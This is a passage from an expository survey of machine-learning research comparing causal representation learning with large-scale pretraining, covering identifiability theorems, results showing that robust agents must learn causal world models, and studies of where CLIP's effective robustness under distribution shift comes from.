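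Moving the object from $(Z_1,Z_2)=(1,1)$ to $(1,2)$ changes only its distance, but it changes both numbers in the rotated pair, from $(1.41,\,0)$ to $(2.12,\,0.71)$. A model that had learned the rotated pair would have to relearn two things after a change in one. Almost any other rotation angle would cause the same problem, so there are infinitely many wrong descriptions.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that any two or more independent hidden variables with a density, normal or not, can be mixed without changing their joint distribution. Infinitely many one-to-one transformations $f$ do this while making every entry of $f(\mathbf z)$ depend on every entry of $\mathbf z$. One such $f$ converts each variable to a normal one, rotates the result, and converts back. A method that receives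 only separate observations therefore cannot tell the true variables from these mixtures.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. They also did not find that models with better separated variables needed fewer examples for later tasks. This is a problem for advocates of causal representation learning, who hope that easier learning will be one of its benefits. The experiments used small models on simple pictures, so they are of historical interest. The theorem still holds, but it only rules out recovery for arbitrary data by a method without built-in preferences. Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit.

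### What a label, a partner or a next word adds

Pretraining data usually pair each observation with related information. A photograph comes with a label, a caption or an altered copy, and a word comes with the words before it. Several theorems show that this extra structure can be enough to recover the latent variables behind the data.

Classification is the easiest case to follow. Let the hidden variables of a picture form a vector $z$ of length 1 with $d$ entries, and let the picture determine $z$. Pictures of class $c$ cluster around a centre $v_c$, with a density proportional to $\exp(\kappa\,v_c\cdot z)$, and all classes are equally common and equally spread out. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds between classes $a$ and $b$ are then $\kappa(v_a-v_b)\cdot z$. An ordinary classifier computes features $f(x)$ and gives each class the score $w_c\cdot f(x)$, so its own log-odds are $(w_a-w_b)\cdot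 f(x)$. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is lowest when the two agree:

$$(w_a-w_b)\cdot f(x)=\kappa\,(v_a-v_b)\cdot z\qquad\text{for all } a,b.$$

If the differences between centres point in $d$ independent directions, one can solve these equations for $z$. With $d$ features, the solution has the form $f(x)=Az$ for some invertible matrix $A$. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) proves a result of this kind, and if the network also scales its features to length 1, $A$ can only rotate or reflect. Training on labels alone therefore limits the possible distortions of the hidden variables to linear ones.

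Labels leave out any factor that does not typically differ between classes. If no class is typically brighter than another, for example, the class centres do not differ in lighting, and lighting drops out of every equation. Background does differ between cows and camels, so the features will encode it along with shape. ImageNet's thousand classes may well supply enough directions, but they are unlikely to be equally spread out, and a picture of a cow half hidden behind a barn is unlikely to determine everything about the cow.

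Contrastive learning uses related pictures instead of labels. The network receives a picture, a related partner (often another crop of the same photograph) and many unrelated pictures, and has to find the partner. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) assumes that the hidden vectors are spread evenly over a sphere and that the partner's vector $\tilde z$ has a density proportional to $\exp(\kappa\,z\cdot\tilde z)$ around the original's vector $z$. By the same matching of log-odds, the best features satisfy $f(x)\cdot f(\tilde x)=z\cdot\tilde z$ for every pair. Only rotations and reflections preserve all these products, so the remaining ambiguity is the same as in the lighting example. If partners differ more in some directions than in others, the true axes can become recoverable too. Real pairs do differ unevenly, since cropping moves an animal far across the frame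 but never changes its species. But real scenes are not close to evenly spread, since daylight is much more common than moonlight, and cows on grass than cows on sand.

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) makes weaker assumptions and proves a weaker result. It divides the hidden variables into content, which stays the same when someone alters a picture, and style, which may change. Training pushes the features of the two copies to agree, and also to spread out as widely as possible. If the features agree, they cannot depend on style, and if they also spread out fully, they cannot discard any content. In this ideal case, they are an invertible function of the content. Any invertible function will do, so the features may still mix content variables such as shape and distance. The proof allows content to influence style, but requires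 every style variable to change in some of the pairs. Researchers can nearly guarantee this for colour by recolouring the pictures. But recolouring and cropping rarely turn a pasture into a beach, so much of the background counts as content. Whoever chooses the alterations supplies causal knowledge, as with the edited hair colours.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) studies what language models can recover. Its hidden variables are discrete concepts, such as the language or tense of a passage, and it does not require a one-to-one relation between concepts and text. If the vocabulary is varied enough and the text nearly reveals the concepts, the features that predict the next word are approximately a linear transformation of $\log P(c\mid x)$, the log-probabilities of each combination of concepts $c$ given the text $x$ so far. The first condition is plausible for a vocabulary of tens of thousands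 of words, but the second is doubtful for short or ambiguous passages. The paper's experiments include Pythia-1.4b, an open language model, and use sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite features as a few active components) to separate its features. With the paper's own version of these autoencoders, the correlation with a known concept ranged from 0.49 for the relation between a country and its capital to 0.88 for turning adjectives into adverbs. Exact recovery would give 1, so the concepts were only partly recovered.

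All four results assume unlimited data and a network that reaches the lowest possible loss. The second assumption matters most for rare combinations. If 99 cows in 100 stand on grass, features that blend the animal with its background raise the loss very little, so a network that stops slightly short of the optimum may keep them. When an assumption fails, recovery is no longer guaranteed, but it may still happen. Whether real models recover such variables has to be tested by experiment, so researchers probe vision models for depth and lighting.

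If the experiments come out well and the features are $Az$, a linear probe trained on some true distances can recover distance, which is much better than having it arbitrarily distorted. But varying distance alone still requires finding $A$, or at least its direction for distance. Methods that add causal structure to frozen features must get this information from labels, altered pairs or experiments.

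*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, including Schölkopf, 2024) sets out to connect CRL with the study of foundation models. It aims to recover only chosen concepts, which it defines formally, instead of all the causal variables, and it proves that sufficiently diverse data make this possible. Roughly, a concept is a direction or group of directions in the hidden space, and each dataset selects for some value of it, as a collection of red objects selects for redness. Collecting red objects is much easier than repainting objects, but the collection will also contain more tomatoes than usual, so a recovered concept need not be something that anybody could change on its own. This hardly matters for searching or labelling pictures, but it does matter for predicting what happens after an object is repainted.

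### From variables to arrows

None of these theorems shows that a model can recover the causal relations between the variables. A network with exact features for storks and births would have the same features whether or not storks cause births, because the two cases differ only in how the variables are related.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, take the variables as given and ask when a system must know which variables cause which. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has had a particular treatment. She cannot experiment on the new patients, so to make good decisions she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

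In their theorem, an agent chooses a decision $D$ to make a utility $U$ (profit, or accuracy) as large as possible on average. Somebody tells it which shift $\sigma$ has occurred, and it answers with a rule $\pi_\sigma$ for deciding. Its regret is how much utility it loses compared with the best possible rule $\pi^*_\sigma$ for the same shift. Suppose the regret is never more than $\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U]-\delta\qquad\text{for every }\sigma\in\Sigma.$$

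Then, for almost all decision problems of this kind, anyone who knows $U$ and the list of variables can compute from the rules $\pi_\sigma$ an approximate causal graph and mechanisms $P'$ with

$$\big|P'(v_i\mid \mathbf{pa}_i)-P(v_i\mid \mathbf{pa}_i)\big|\ \le\ \gamma(\delta),$$

where $\gamma(0)=0$ and $\gamma$ grows in proportion to $\delta$ while $\delta$ is small. The graph covers the variables that influence the utility. With $\delta=0$ it is exact, and with $\delta>0$ it may miss weak arrows. The converse also holds, since an approximate causal model is enough to find rules with low regret.

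The set $\Sigma$ contains every local intervention, which changes a variable by a rule that depends only on its own value (fixing it, flipping it, adding 3), and every random mixture of such interventions. The variables must include all common causes, though the agent need not observe them. Richens and Everitt also assume that the decision does not alter the variables on which the utility depends, and that no single decision is best in every environment, since an agent could otherwise ignore its surroundings. "Almost all" excludes only finely tuned problems, such as one where a cause changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

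### A seller who fills cones in advance

The ice cream stall shows how decisions can reveal a causal effect. Before each passer-by arrives, the seller decides whether to fill a cone. A filled cone earns one euro if the passer-by buys it and loses one euro otherwise, and an empty cone earns nothing. If the chance of a purchase is $p$, filling the cone earns $2p-1$ euros on average.

Now tell the seller that a coin will decide the conditions. With probability $q$ everybody in the southern town has to wear shorts, and with probability $1-q$ the police stop all purchases. Filling is then worth

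$$q(2p-1)-(1-q)=2pq-1,\qquad p=P(Y{=}1\mid do(X{=}1)).$$

A perfect seller starts filling cones once $q$ passes $1/(2p)$. If we raise $q$ slowly, the seller switches at 0.78, so $p=1/(2\times0.78)=64\%$, the same figure that the previous section derived from the weather records. We have learned the effect of putting people in shorts without asking the seller about it.

With long trousers, the seller again switches at 0.78, so shorts have no effect on purchases. The same test works for the weather. We can only imagine controlling it, but the theorem requires good decisions under such shifts too. Under guaranteed sun, the seller switches at 0.56, which implies that 90% of customers buy. Under guaranteed cloud, the seller would not fill a cone anyway, so the alternative in the mixture has to be that everybody buys. The seller then stops filling at $q=0.67$, which implies that 25% buy. We can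 therefore infer from the decisions that there is an arrow from sun to ice cream and none from shorts.

A seller who mistakes the 77% in ordinary records for an effect would switch at 0.65. Just above that point, he fills cones that lose 17 cents each on average. If his regret never exceeds 5 cents, he has to switch between 0.74 and 0.82, and we would infer a $p$ between 61% and 67%. As in the theorem's error bound, the smaller the regret, the closer the implied effect is to the true one.

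For larger problems, Richens and Everitt work backwards from the utility. They fix every variable except one and find that variable's distribution from the switching points. Its parents are the variables whose fixed values alter this distribution. They tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated problems with two hidden binary variables and recovered the causal model from the decisions, with accuracy that depended on the regret.

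Richens and Everitt point out that if an agent acts well under every intervention, its decisions determine the causal relations among all the variables upstream of its utility, including ones it never observes. This is more surprising than it may first appear, because the decisions reveal only which option is better for that one utility.

### Why both sides cite it

Richens and Everitt present their result as a justification for CRL, because a method that generalises across enough shifts must have learned a causal model. A supporter of scaling can also accept the proof, since it holds for any architecture and training method. If a pretrained model turns out to be robust, it has already learned the causal model, and nobody needs to build one in. They also suggest that training across many domains favours learning causal structure, which could help explain general competence in models with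 narrow training objectives.

The theorem shows that robustness implies causal knowledge, but it does not address whether scale produces robustness. Richens and Everitt state that an incentive to learn a causal model is not enough, since no agent can learn one that its training data do not determine. Suppose a system predicts a label $Y$ from features $X$, where in fact $Y$ causes $X$. Even unlimited records of the pair do not determine the causal direction, so no training method can guarantee low regret under all interventions on $X$ and $Y$ without further assumptions. Unlabelled features from the new environment can help, because an intervention on $Y$ will affect $X$ if $Y$ causes $X$. Explicit causal methods are limited by what their data determine as much as pretraining is.

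The theorem's robustness is also far stricter than robustness in the usual sense. The shape rule for cows and camels is right 82% of the time everywhere, and it does best in the worst case. But it has a regret of at least 8 points in a country where the colour rule is right 90% of the time, and also on the coast, where the reverse rule ("sand means cow") is right 90% of the time. The theorem requires an agent that, once told about the coast, makes nearly the best use of sand as well. A classifier with one stable rule doesn't meet this requirement, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and it can be dependable without a causal model of habitats.

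That makes the result hard to use as evidence about any existing system. The theorem requires robustness to all mixtures of all local interventions, and a pretrained model that handles a dozen shifts has not met that condition. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer shifts to imply a less complete causal model, which seems right. But anyone who applies the theorem to a real model has to say which shifts the model handles and which arrows in the causal graph it needs to handle them.

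### Two objections

*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, calls the result a real advance but finds it unnatural that the agent receives the intervention as an input. People learn that it is raining through their senses, whereas this agent is told about each change from outside the world it acts in. Richens and Everitt had anticipated this objection. An agent that copes without being told about a change could also be given the description and ignore it, so it must know everything that an agent relying on the description must know. The logic is sound, but fewer agents will qualify, because a real model would have to recognise each shift from its inputs, as the handwriting network did from 25 characters. Where the inputs carry no trace of the shift, the model cannot achieve low regret.

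The post's other objection is that "world model" is a claim about an agent's internal structure, while the proof concerns only behaviour. An outsider who questions the seller about enough values of $q$ can reconstruct a causal graph, but this does not show that the seller uses one. An enormous table listing the best decision for every shift would pass the same test. The outsider also supplies the list of variables, so the theorem does not show that the seller divides the world into sun, shorts and ice cream.

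This objection limits how far the theorem supports the encoding claim. Low regret guarantees that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but finding it as a separate, changeable feature requires probing the network and intervening on it. The objection weakens the intervention claim much less, because that claim concerns whether the model's predictions are correct, however the model stores them.

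### New goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a companion result that comes closer to how people use AI agents. Here the environment stays the same and the goals change. The agent sees the full state of the environment, and a goal can consist of up to $n$ steps in order. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Then its choices determine the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

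$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof again uses bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time. The robot is given a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: press the left button and then see the door open at most $k$ times in a long series of pushes, or press the right button and then see it open more than $k$ times. A competent robot switches from right to left as $k$ rises past about 70% of the pushes, so the switching point reveals the probability. With $\delta=0.1$, the formula allows an error of about 10 percentage points for goals of 51 steps and 3 points for goals of 501. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent's goals concern only the next state, its choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities, even if it is optimal.

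In their experiment, with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's condition. The recovered probabilities were still accurate as long as average regret was low, and the error shrank with longer goals at about the rate in the formula. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) has since proved a version of the theorem for average regret that also covers agents that choose partly at random.

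Others have relaxed the assumption that the agent sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents with incomplete information, and *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) does so for environments that restart. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes the explicit description of the task, so the agent has to work out its situation from experience and remember it. It also reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the 2024 theorem to problems in which decisions alter the environment, a case Richens and Everitt had left out.

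These agents must know the effects of their own actions, which is a kind of causal knowledge, but they don't need to know which of two things in the environment causes the other. Suppose the state at each moment consists of $X$ and $Y$, and $X$ influences $Y$ within the same moment. An agent can plan perfectly from the probabilities of the next state, and those probabilities are almost always compatible with either causal direction. To cope with interventions on $X$ or $Y$, however, the agent must know the direction, so Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. An agent's ability to achieve any goal in one environment therefore doesn't prove that it will cope when the causal structure of that environment changes.

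Counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in the same case under a different action, are even harder to recover. Suppose half of patients recover on each of two drugs. The same patients might recover whichever drug they take, or each patient might respond to exactly one of them. An agent can know both recovery rates exactly without knowing which of these is true, and Nayebi proves that even perfect performance on the test goals does not in general settle such questions.

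## Measuring robustness and tracing it to the training data

Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes a system that already copes with many distribution shifts. Only experiments can show whether large-scale pretraining produces such systems. For image classifiers, the usual measure is effective robustness, introduced in 2020. In 2021, CLIP scored far higher on this measure than earlier models, which gave critics of explicit causal methods their strongest early evidence. Other researchers then tried to find the source of the gain.

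### The line that ordinary models follow

Suppose one classifier gets 80% of ordinary test pictures right and 75% of pictures from a shifted test set, while another gets 90% and 76%. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to separate robustness from accuracy. The second classifier is better on both tests, but it loses 14 points under the shift, while the first loses only 5. To compare their robustness fairly, we need to know what accuracy to expect from each classifier under the shift, given its accuracy on ordinary pictures.

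To find out, they fitted a line to the results of 78 standard ImageNet classifiers, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues later did. Every classifier did worse on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet's own test set, and the points lay almost exactly on the line. With $x$ for ordinary accuracy, its formula is

$$\beta(x)=\operatorname{logit}^{-1}\big(w\operatorname{logit}(x)+b\big),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x},$$

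and the effective robustness of a model $f$ is its height above the line,

$$\rho(f)=\operatorname{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\operatorname{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where $\operatorname{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the ordinary test set and $\operatorname{acc}_2$ accuracy on the shifted one.

In a made-up example, one standard model gets 60% on ordinary pictures and 40% under the shift, and another gets 80% and 64%. The shift lowers the first model's odds, $x/(1-x)$, from 1.5 to 0.67 and the second's from 4 to 1.78. Both are multiplied by 4/9, so the line has $w=1$ and $b=\ln(4/9)$. For a pretrained model with an ordinary accuracy of 75%, or odds of 3, the line predicts odds of 4/3 under the shift, which is 57.1%. If the model actually gets 70%, its effective robustness is 12.9 points. A large standard model with 90% and 80% beats the pretrained model on both tests but has an effective robustness of zero, because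 its odds fall from 9 to 4, as the line predicts.

The logit scale matters here because a straight line through the raw percentages would predict 76% for the large standard model, making it appear to have 4 points of robustness that come only from the choice of scale. The same line would predict 88% for a perfect classifier.

A model can also gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. If the large standard model answers at random half the time, with a thousand classes to choose from, its accuracy falls to about 45% on the original test and 40% under the shift. The line predicts only 26.7% under the shift for a model with 45% original accuracy, so its effective robustness is now 13.3 points, more than the pretrained model's. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much a modification changes accuracy under the shift. For the random answers, it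 is minus 40 points.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested how widely such lines hold, using more than 3,000 trained models that ranged from nearest neighbours to large neural networks. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, and 98.4% for satellite images. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples moved it along the line but not off it. Pretraining on ImageNet left the satellite models on the same line, so it gave them no effective robustness. On camera-trap pictures, the pretrained models followed a different line.

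Models' accuracies on familiar and new data do not always fall along a line. On tissue slides from different hospitals, models that were right 95% of the time at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% at a new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data and nuisance features can even make one accuracy fall as the other rises. Effective robustness has no clear meaning in such cases, and a hospital would have to test each model on its own slides.

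By this measure, almost no method improved robustness before 2021. Taori and colleagues examined 204 models, 86 of which had some feature meant to make them robust, and found that most of these features did not help against natural shifts. Training on more data was the only approach that helped in several cases, but it did not help consistently. On ImageNet-V2, one model trained with 300 million Google images gained 1.1 points, while another trained with the same images lost 0.23 points.

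### CLIP and the vanishing gap

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the web and their accompanying texts. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP picks the caption that fits best. Researchers call this zero-shot use because CLIP needs no labelled examples from ImageNet.

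They tested CLIP on seven natural shifts from ImageNet, including sketches, artistic renditions (ImageNet-R), household objects at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds (ObjectNet), photographs that had fooled an earlier network (ImageNet-A), and video frames. Every zero-shot CLIP model lay well above the line of the ImageNet models. The gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift shrank by up to 75%. This is about the same reduction as in the invented example, where the pretrained model's gap is 5 points instead of 17.9. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) ran a broader set of tests and confirmed the gain on natural shifts, but generally found no gain in its other tests.

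Radford and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to CLIP's frozen features, using ImageNet's labelled training pictures, and most of the effective robustness disappeared. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly. Accuracy dropped by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.8 on sketches, and rose noticeably only on ImageNet-V2.

The loss of effective robustness sounds worse than it is. On the invented line, a model that goes from 76.2% to 85.4% on ordinary pictures should gain 13.5 points under the shift, so it loses 13.5 points of effective robustness if its accuracy there stays the same. The adapted CLIP was hardly worse on unusual pictures than before, but its 9-point gain on ImageNet brought no improvement elsewhere, although the underlying features had not changed. ERM on good features can evidently learn something that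 works only for ImageNet, so explicit causal methods could still help, contrary to the added-value claim.

### Captions, loss or pictures

CLIP was trained on more data than earlier classifiers, and on different data. It also used captions instead of labels, a contrastive loss, and written prompts at test time. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these differences one by one in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

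To isolate the effect of the captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They used CLIP's method to train one set of models on the pictures and this text, and trained another set on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. Both sets followed roughly the same line, far below the original CLIP, so learning from language had not made the models noticeably more robust.

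They also ran the reverse test, keeping CLIP-style pictures but removing nearly all the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned pictures from Flickr. They first trained a network on the pictures alone, then trained it to classify using the 11% whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's and higher than that of ImageNet models.

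Fang and colleagues found that contrastive losses added little or no robustness when used on ImageNet. Varying the prompts in over a hundred ways changed effective robustness only as much as mixing in random answers would. Earlier work had ruled out dataset size, since training on a random tenth of a dataset leaves a model on the same line. That left the choice of pictures. Fang and colleagues credit the greater diversity of CLIP's data, but ImageNet and YFCC differ in many ways, and their experiments do not show that diversity is the difference responsible.

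### More sources, less robustness

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of diversity in *Quality Not Quantity*. They trained CLIP models on six collections from different parts of the web, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo agency Shutterstock, with 5 to 15 million pictures from each. No source was best on every shift. Shutterstock's pictures gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit's gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet.

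Mixing sources did not combine these strengths, as it should have if variety were what made CLIP robust. Models trained half on Flickr pictures and half on LAION (a large public collection of captioned web pictures) lay between the line for Flickr and the line for LAION. Using all 30 million pictures from both did not help, and neither did averaging the outputs of models trained separately.

A simple model shows why. Let each picture be a point $y\theta$ plus noise, where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ for the two classes and the arrow $\theta$ is the direction in which the classes differ. Each source and each test set has its own arrow. For a linear classifier trained on a source with arrow $\theta$, Nguyen and colleagues show that, with many features and much data,

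$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\operatorname{acc}_2)}{\Phi^{-1}(\operatorname{acc}_1)}\approx\frac{\rho_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{\rho_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)}.$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the arrows of the ordinary and shifted test sets, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ measure how clearly the classes stand out from the noise in each, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit, a scale much like the logit. Adding more of the same training data raises both accuracies, but the amount of data cancels from the ratio, so the model moves along its line rather than off it.

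Suppose the arrows for photographs and sketches are 60 degrees apart and equally noisy. Training on a source whose arrow coincides with that of photographs gives a ratio of 0.5, and training on a source whose arrow is halfway between the two gives a ratio of 1. An equal mixture of these sources has an arrow 15 degrees from that of photographs and gives a ratio of 0.73. Among models with 84% accuracy on photographs, those trained on the first source get 69% on sketches, those trained on the second get 84%, and those trained on the mixture get 77%. Models trained on the mixture are therefore less robust than models trained on the second source alone.

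These results weaken the idea that variety is valuable in itself. A source helps with a particular shift if it contains the right sort of picture, and adding unrelated pictures reduces that benefit. Mixing sources still makes sense for a laboratory that doesn't know which shift its users will meet, because the mixture is more robust to each shift than the worst source for that shift. Intermediate effective robustness also does not mean intermediate accuracy. A model trained on 30 million pictures may do better on sketches than one trained on the best 15 million, because it does better at everything.

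### Taking out the look-alikes

If performance depends on training on the right sort of picture, CLIP may have done well on sketches because it had seen those very sketches. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for copies of test pictures. Across 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points. But drawings in the training data could have helped CLIP without being copies of the test sketches.

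*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) measured how close each test picture was to its nearest neighbour in LAION, using a CLIP model's feature space. Test sketches with no close match in LAION were classified correctly 35% of the time, and those with a near copy up to 69%. This gap alone is weak evidence that similarity improves accuracy, since common objects probably have more close matches and may be easier to classify anyway.

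So they retrained CLIP on about 200 million LAION pictures plus ImageNet, after removing every picture that was closer to a test sketch than that sketch's nearest neighbour in ImageNet. This took out 8.3 million pictures and left the test sketches as far from CLIP's training data as from ImageNet. Accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary pictures, 68.3%, would get roughly 14% on sketches. The look-alikes therefore accounted for only about 5 of the 36 points by which the original CLIP exceeded such a model.

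CLIP seemed to have learned something general from the scale and diversity of its training data, although the pruning removed a drawing of a dog only if it closely resembled a test picture. Drawings of cats, chairs and other dogs stayed in. Mayilvahanan and colleagues left open whether CLIP could recognise a drawing of a dog by combining what it learned from photographs of dogs and drawings of other things. If it can, that would support both sides of the debate, since a model that separates what a picture shows from how it was made has learned something very like two causal variables.

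### Training on photographs alone

Most of the same researchers then removed the drawings altogether in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, based mainly on whether the picture kept fine texture. They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort 200 million pictures and kept only the confident decisions, which gave 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. At least 6.4% of the pictures left after the 2023 pruning, more than ten million, were renditions.

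They trained CLIP from scratch on four sets of 57 million pictures and tested it on five cleaned-up test sets of photographs and seven of renditions. Average accuracies were as follows.

| Training pictures | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
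| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random sample. Putting renditions back restored the accuracy and lowered accuracy on photographs by about a point. The swapped sets are the most important evidence because they rule out the explanation that filtering had merely left a poorer collection. In a separate comparison at five training sizes from 4 to 57 million images, the photograph-only model kept only about 0.4 of the accuracy on most rendition tests, and there was no sign that more photographs would close the gap.

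The paper concludes that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains. The evidence for this is strong for drawings. About 2% of the validation pictures that the classifier confidently labelled as photographs were something else. At that rate, more than a million non-photographs remained in the training data, so the experiment, if anything, favoured CLIP.

Another result from the same experiment fits this conclusion less well. On ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which contain only photographs, CLIP trained only on photographs was as robust as CLIP trained on the full dataset. Its advantage over ImageNet models on photographs with odd angles and backgrounds therefore does not depend on drawings. It may depend on similar photographs in the training data, which the experiment did not remove. Testing this would be more difficult, because sorting photographs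 by viewpoint is harder than telling a photograph from a sketch.

### Home advantage

The line itself is also a problem, because all these comparisons use ImageNet as the ordinary test set, and ImageNet is in-distribution only for models trained on it.

In another example using the invented line, two models both get 57% under a shift. The one trained on ImageNet gets 75% on ImageNet's test set and 60% on a test set of web pictures. The one trained on web pictures gets 60% on ImageNet's test set and 75% on the web test set. Measured against ImageNet, the web model should get 40% under the shift, so it appears to have 17 points of effective robustness, while the ImageNet model has none. If a line with the same numbers holds for the web test set, measuring against that set gives the ImageNet model the 17 points and the web model none. Each model looks robust when measured against the other's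 test set, because its lower score there lowers the accuracy we expect of it under the shift.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, found this reversal in real models trained on ImageNet and on Flickr pictures. They propose predicting accuracy under shift from both test sets at once,

$$\beta(x,y)=\operatorname{logit}^{-1}\big(w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b\big),$$

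with $x$ for accuracy on ImageNet and $y$ for accuracy on pictures held out from the other training set. For 14 models trained on LAION, average effective robustness over four shifts fell from 5.96 points to zero. The new formula also fitted much better. For ImageNet-R it explained 98% of the variation among models, where ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22%. For larger LAION models that other researchers had trained, the gain on sketches went from 38.9 points to minus 1.3.

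Shi and colleagues' conclusion that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers is too strong for drawings. The held-out LAION pictures come from a collection that is about 8 to 14% renditions, so a model's score on them already reflects some skill with drawings, and correcting for that score removes part of the robustness we wanted to measure. Their method also assumes that the two ordinary test sets are much closer to each other than either is to the shifted one, which is doubtful here. For classifying sketches, the LAION model is still a better choice than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy. The correction does show that this advantage can be predicted from the LAION model's training data and explained without any special robustness.

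### Does familiarity refute the prediction claim?

Supporters of scaling can accept all of this. They expect pretraining to work because the training data includes images such as sketches and cows on beaches. The CLIP studies support this view for conditions that are common on the web.

But the prediction claim is about unseen environments, so CLIP's scores on sketches are not evidence for it. Sketches seemed new only because people compared them with ImageNet rather than with CLIP's own training data. The photograph-only experiment is closer to a fair test, and the pretrained model did badly on it.

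These studies don't show that a causal method would have done better, because none of them trained one on the same photographs, and it is not obvious how one would have succeeded. A method that selects cues that stay reliable across environments needs environments in which the bad cue fails. In photographs, fur texture goes with cats in every country and every season, so nothing in the data would lead such a method to drop texture in favour of shape. Someone would have to supply drawings or build in the assumption that texture can change, and a few drawings would help the pretrained model as well.

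Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues gradually added renditions, such as drawings, to photograph collections of different sizes. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so the photographs had taught them something about renditions, though much less than renditions themselves did. Pretraining thus reduces the number of examples a model needs to adapt to a new condition. This is valuable when such examples are easy to get, but it doesn't help a hospital that has just installed a new scanner and has no images from it yet.

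Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on handwritten digits and found almost no similar images in its training data, which came from the web. CLIP classified 88% of the digits correctly, less than a logistic regression on the raw pixels. The comparison is uneven, because the regression had learned from digits of exactly this kind. Still, 88% is far above chance for ten classes, though a causal model of handwriting should do much better.

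All these accuracies come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how well the systems of 2025 and 2026 recognise sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues expect their finding to hold at larger scales, because the loss on renditions was steady from 4 to 57 million pictures. But their forecast is about models trained without drawings, which excludes any system trained on the open web. For a current system, the old sketch tests mostly measure how well it handles a familiar kind of picture. Testing its robustness requires a condition absent from its training data, and outsiders cannot confirm that absence when the developer keeps the data private.

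## Looking for shortcuts that survive scale

The photograph-only CLIP did badly on drawings because its training data contained almost none. A shortcut can persist even when nothing is missing from the data. If most cows in a web-scale collection stand on grass, grass is a useful clue however big the collection is. Supporters of scaling expect larger models to rely on the animal anyway, because it is the better clue. We can't check this with average accuracy, which doesn't measure what a model relies on.

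### Comparing groups and editing pictures

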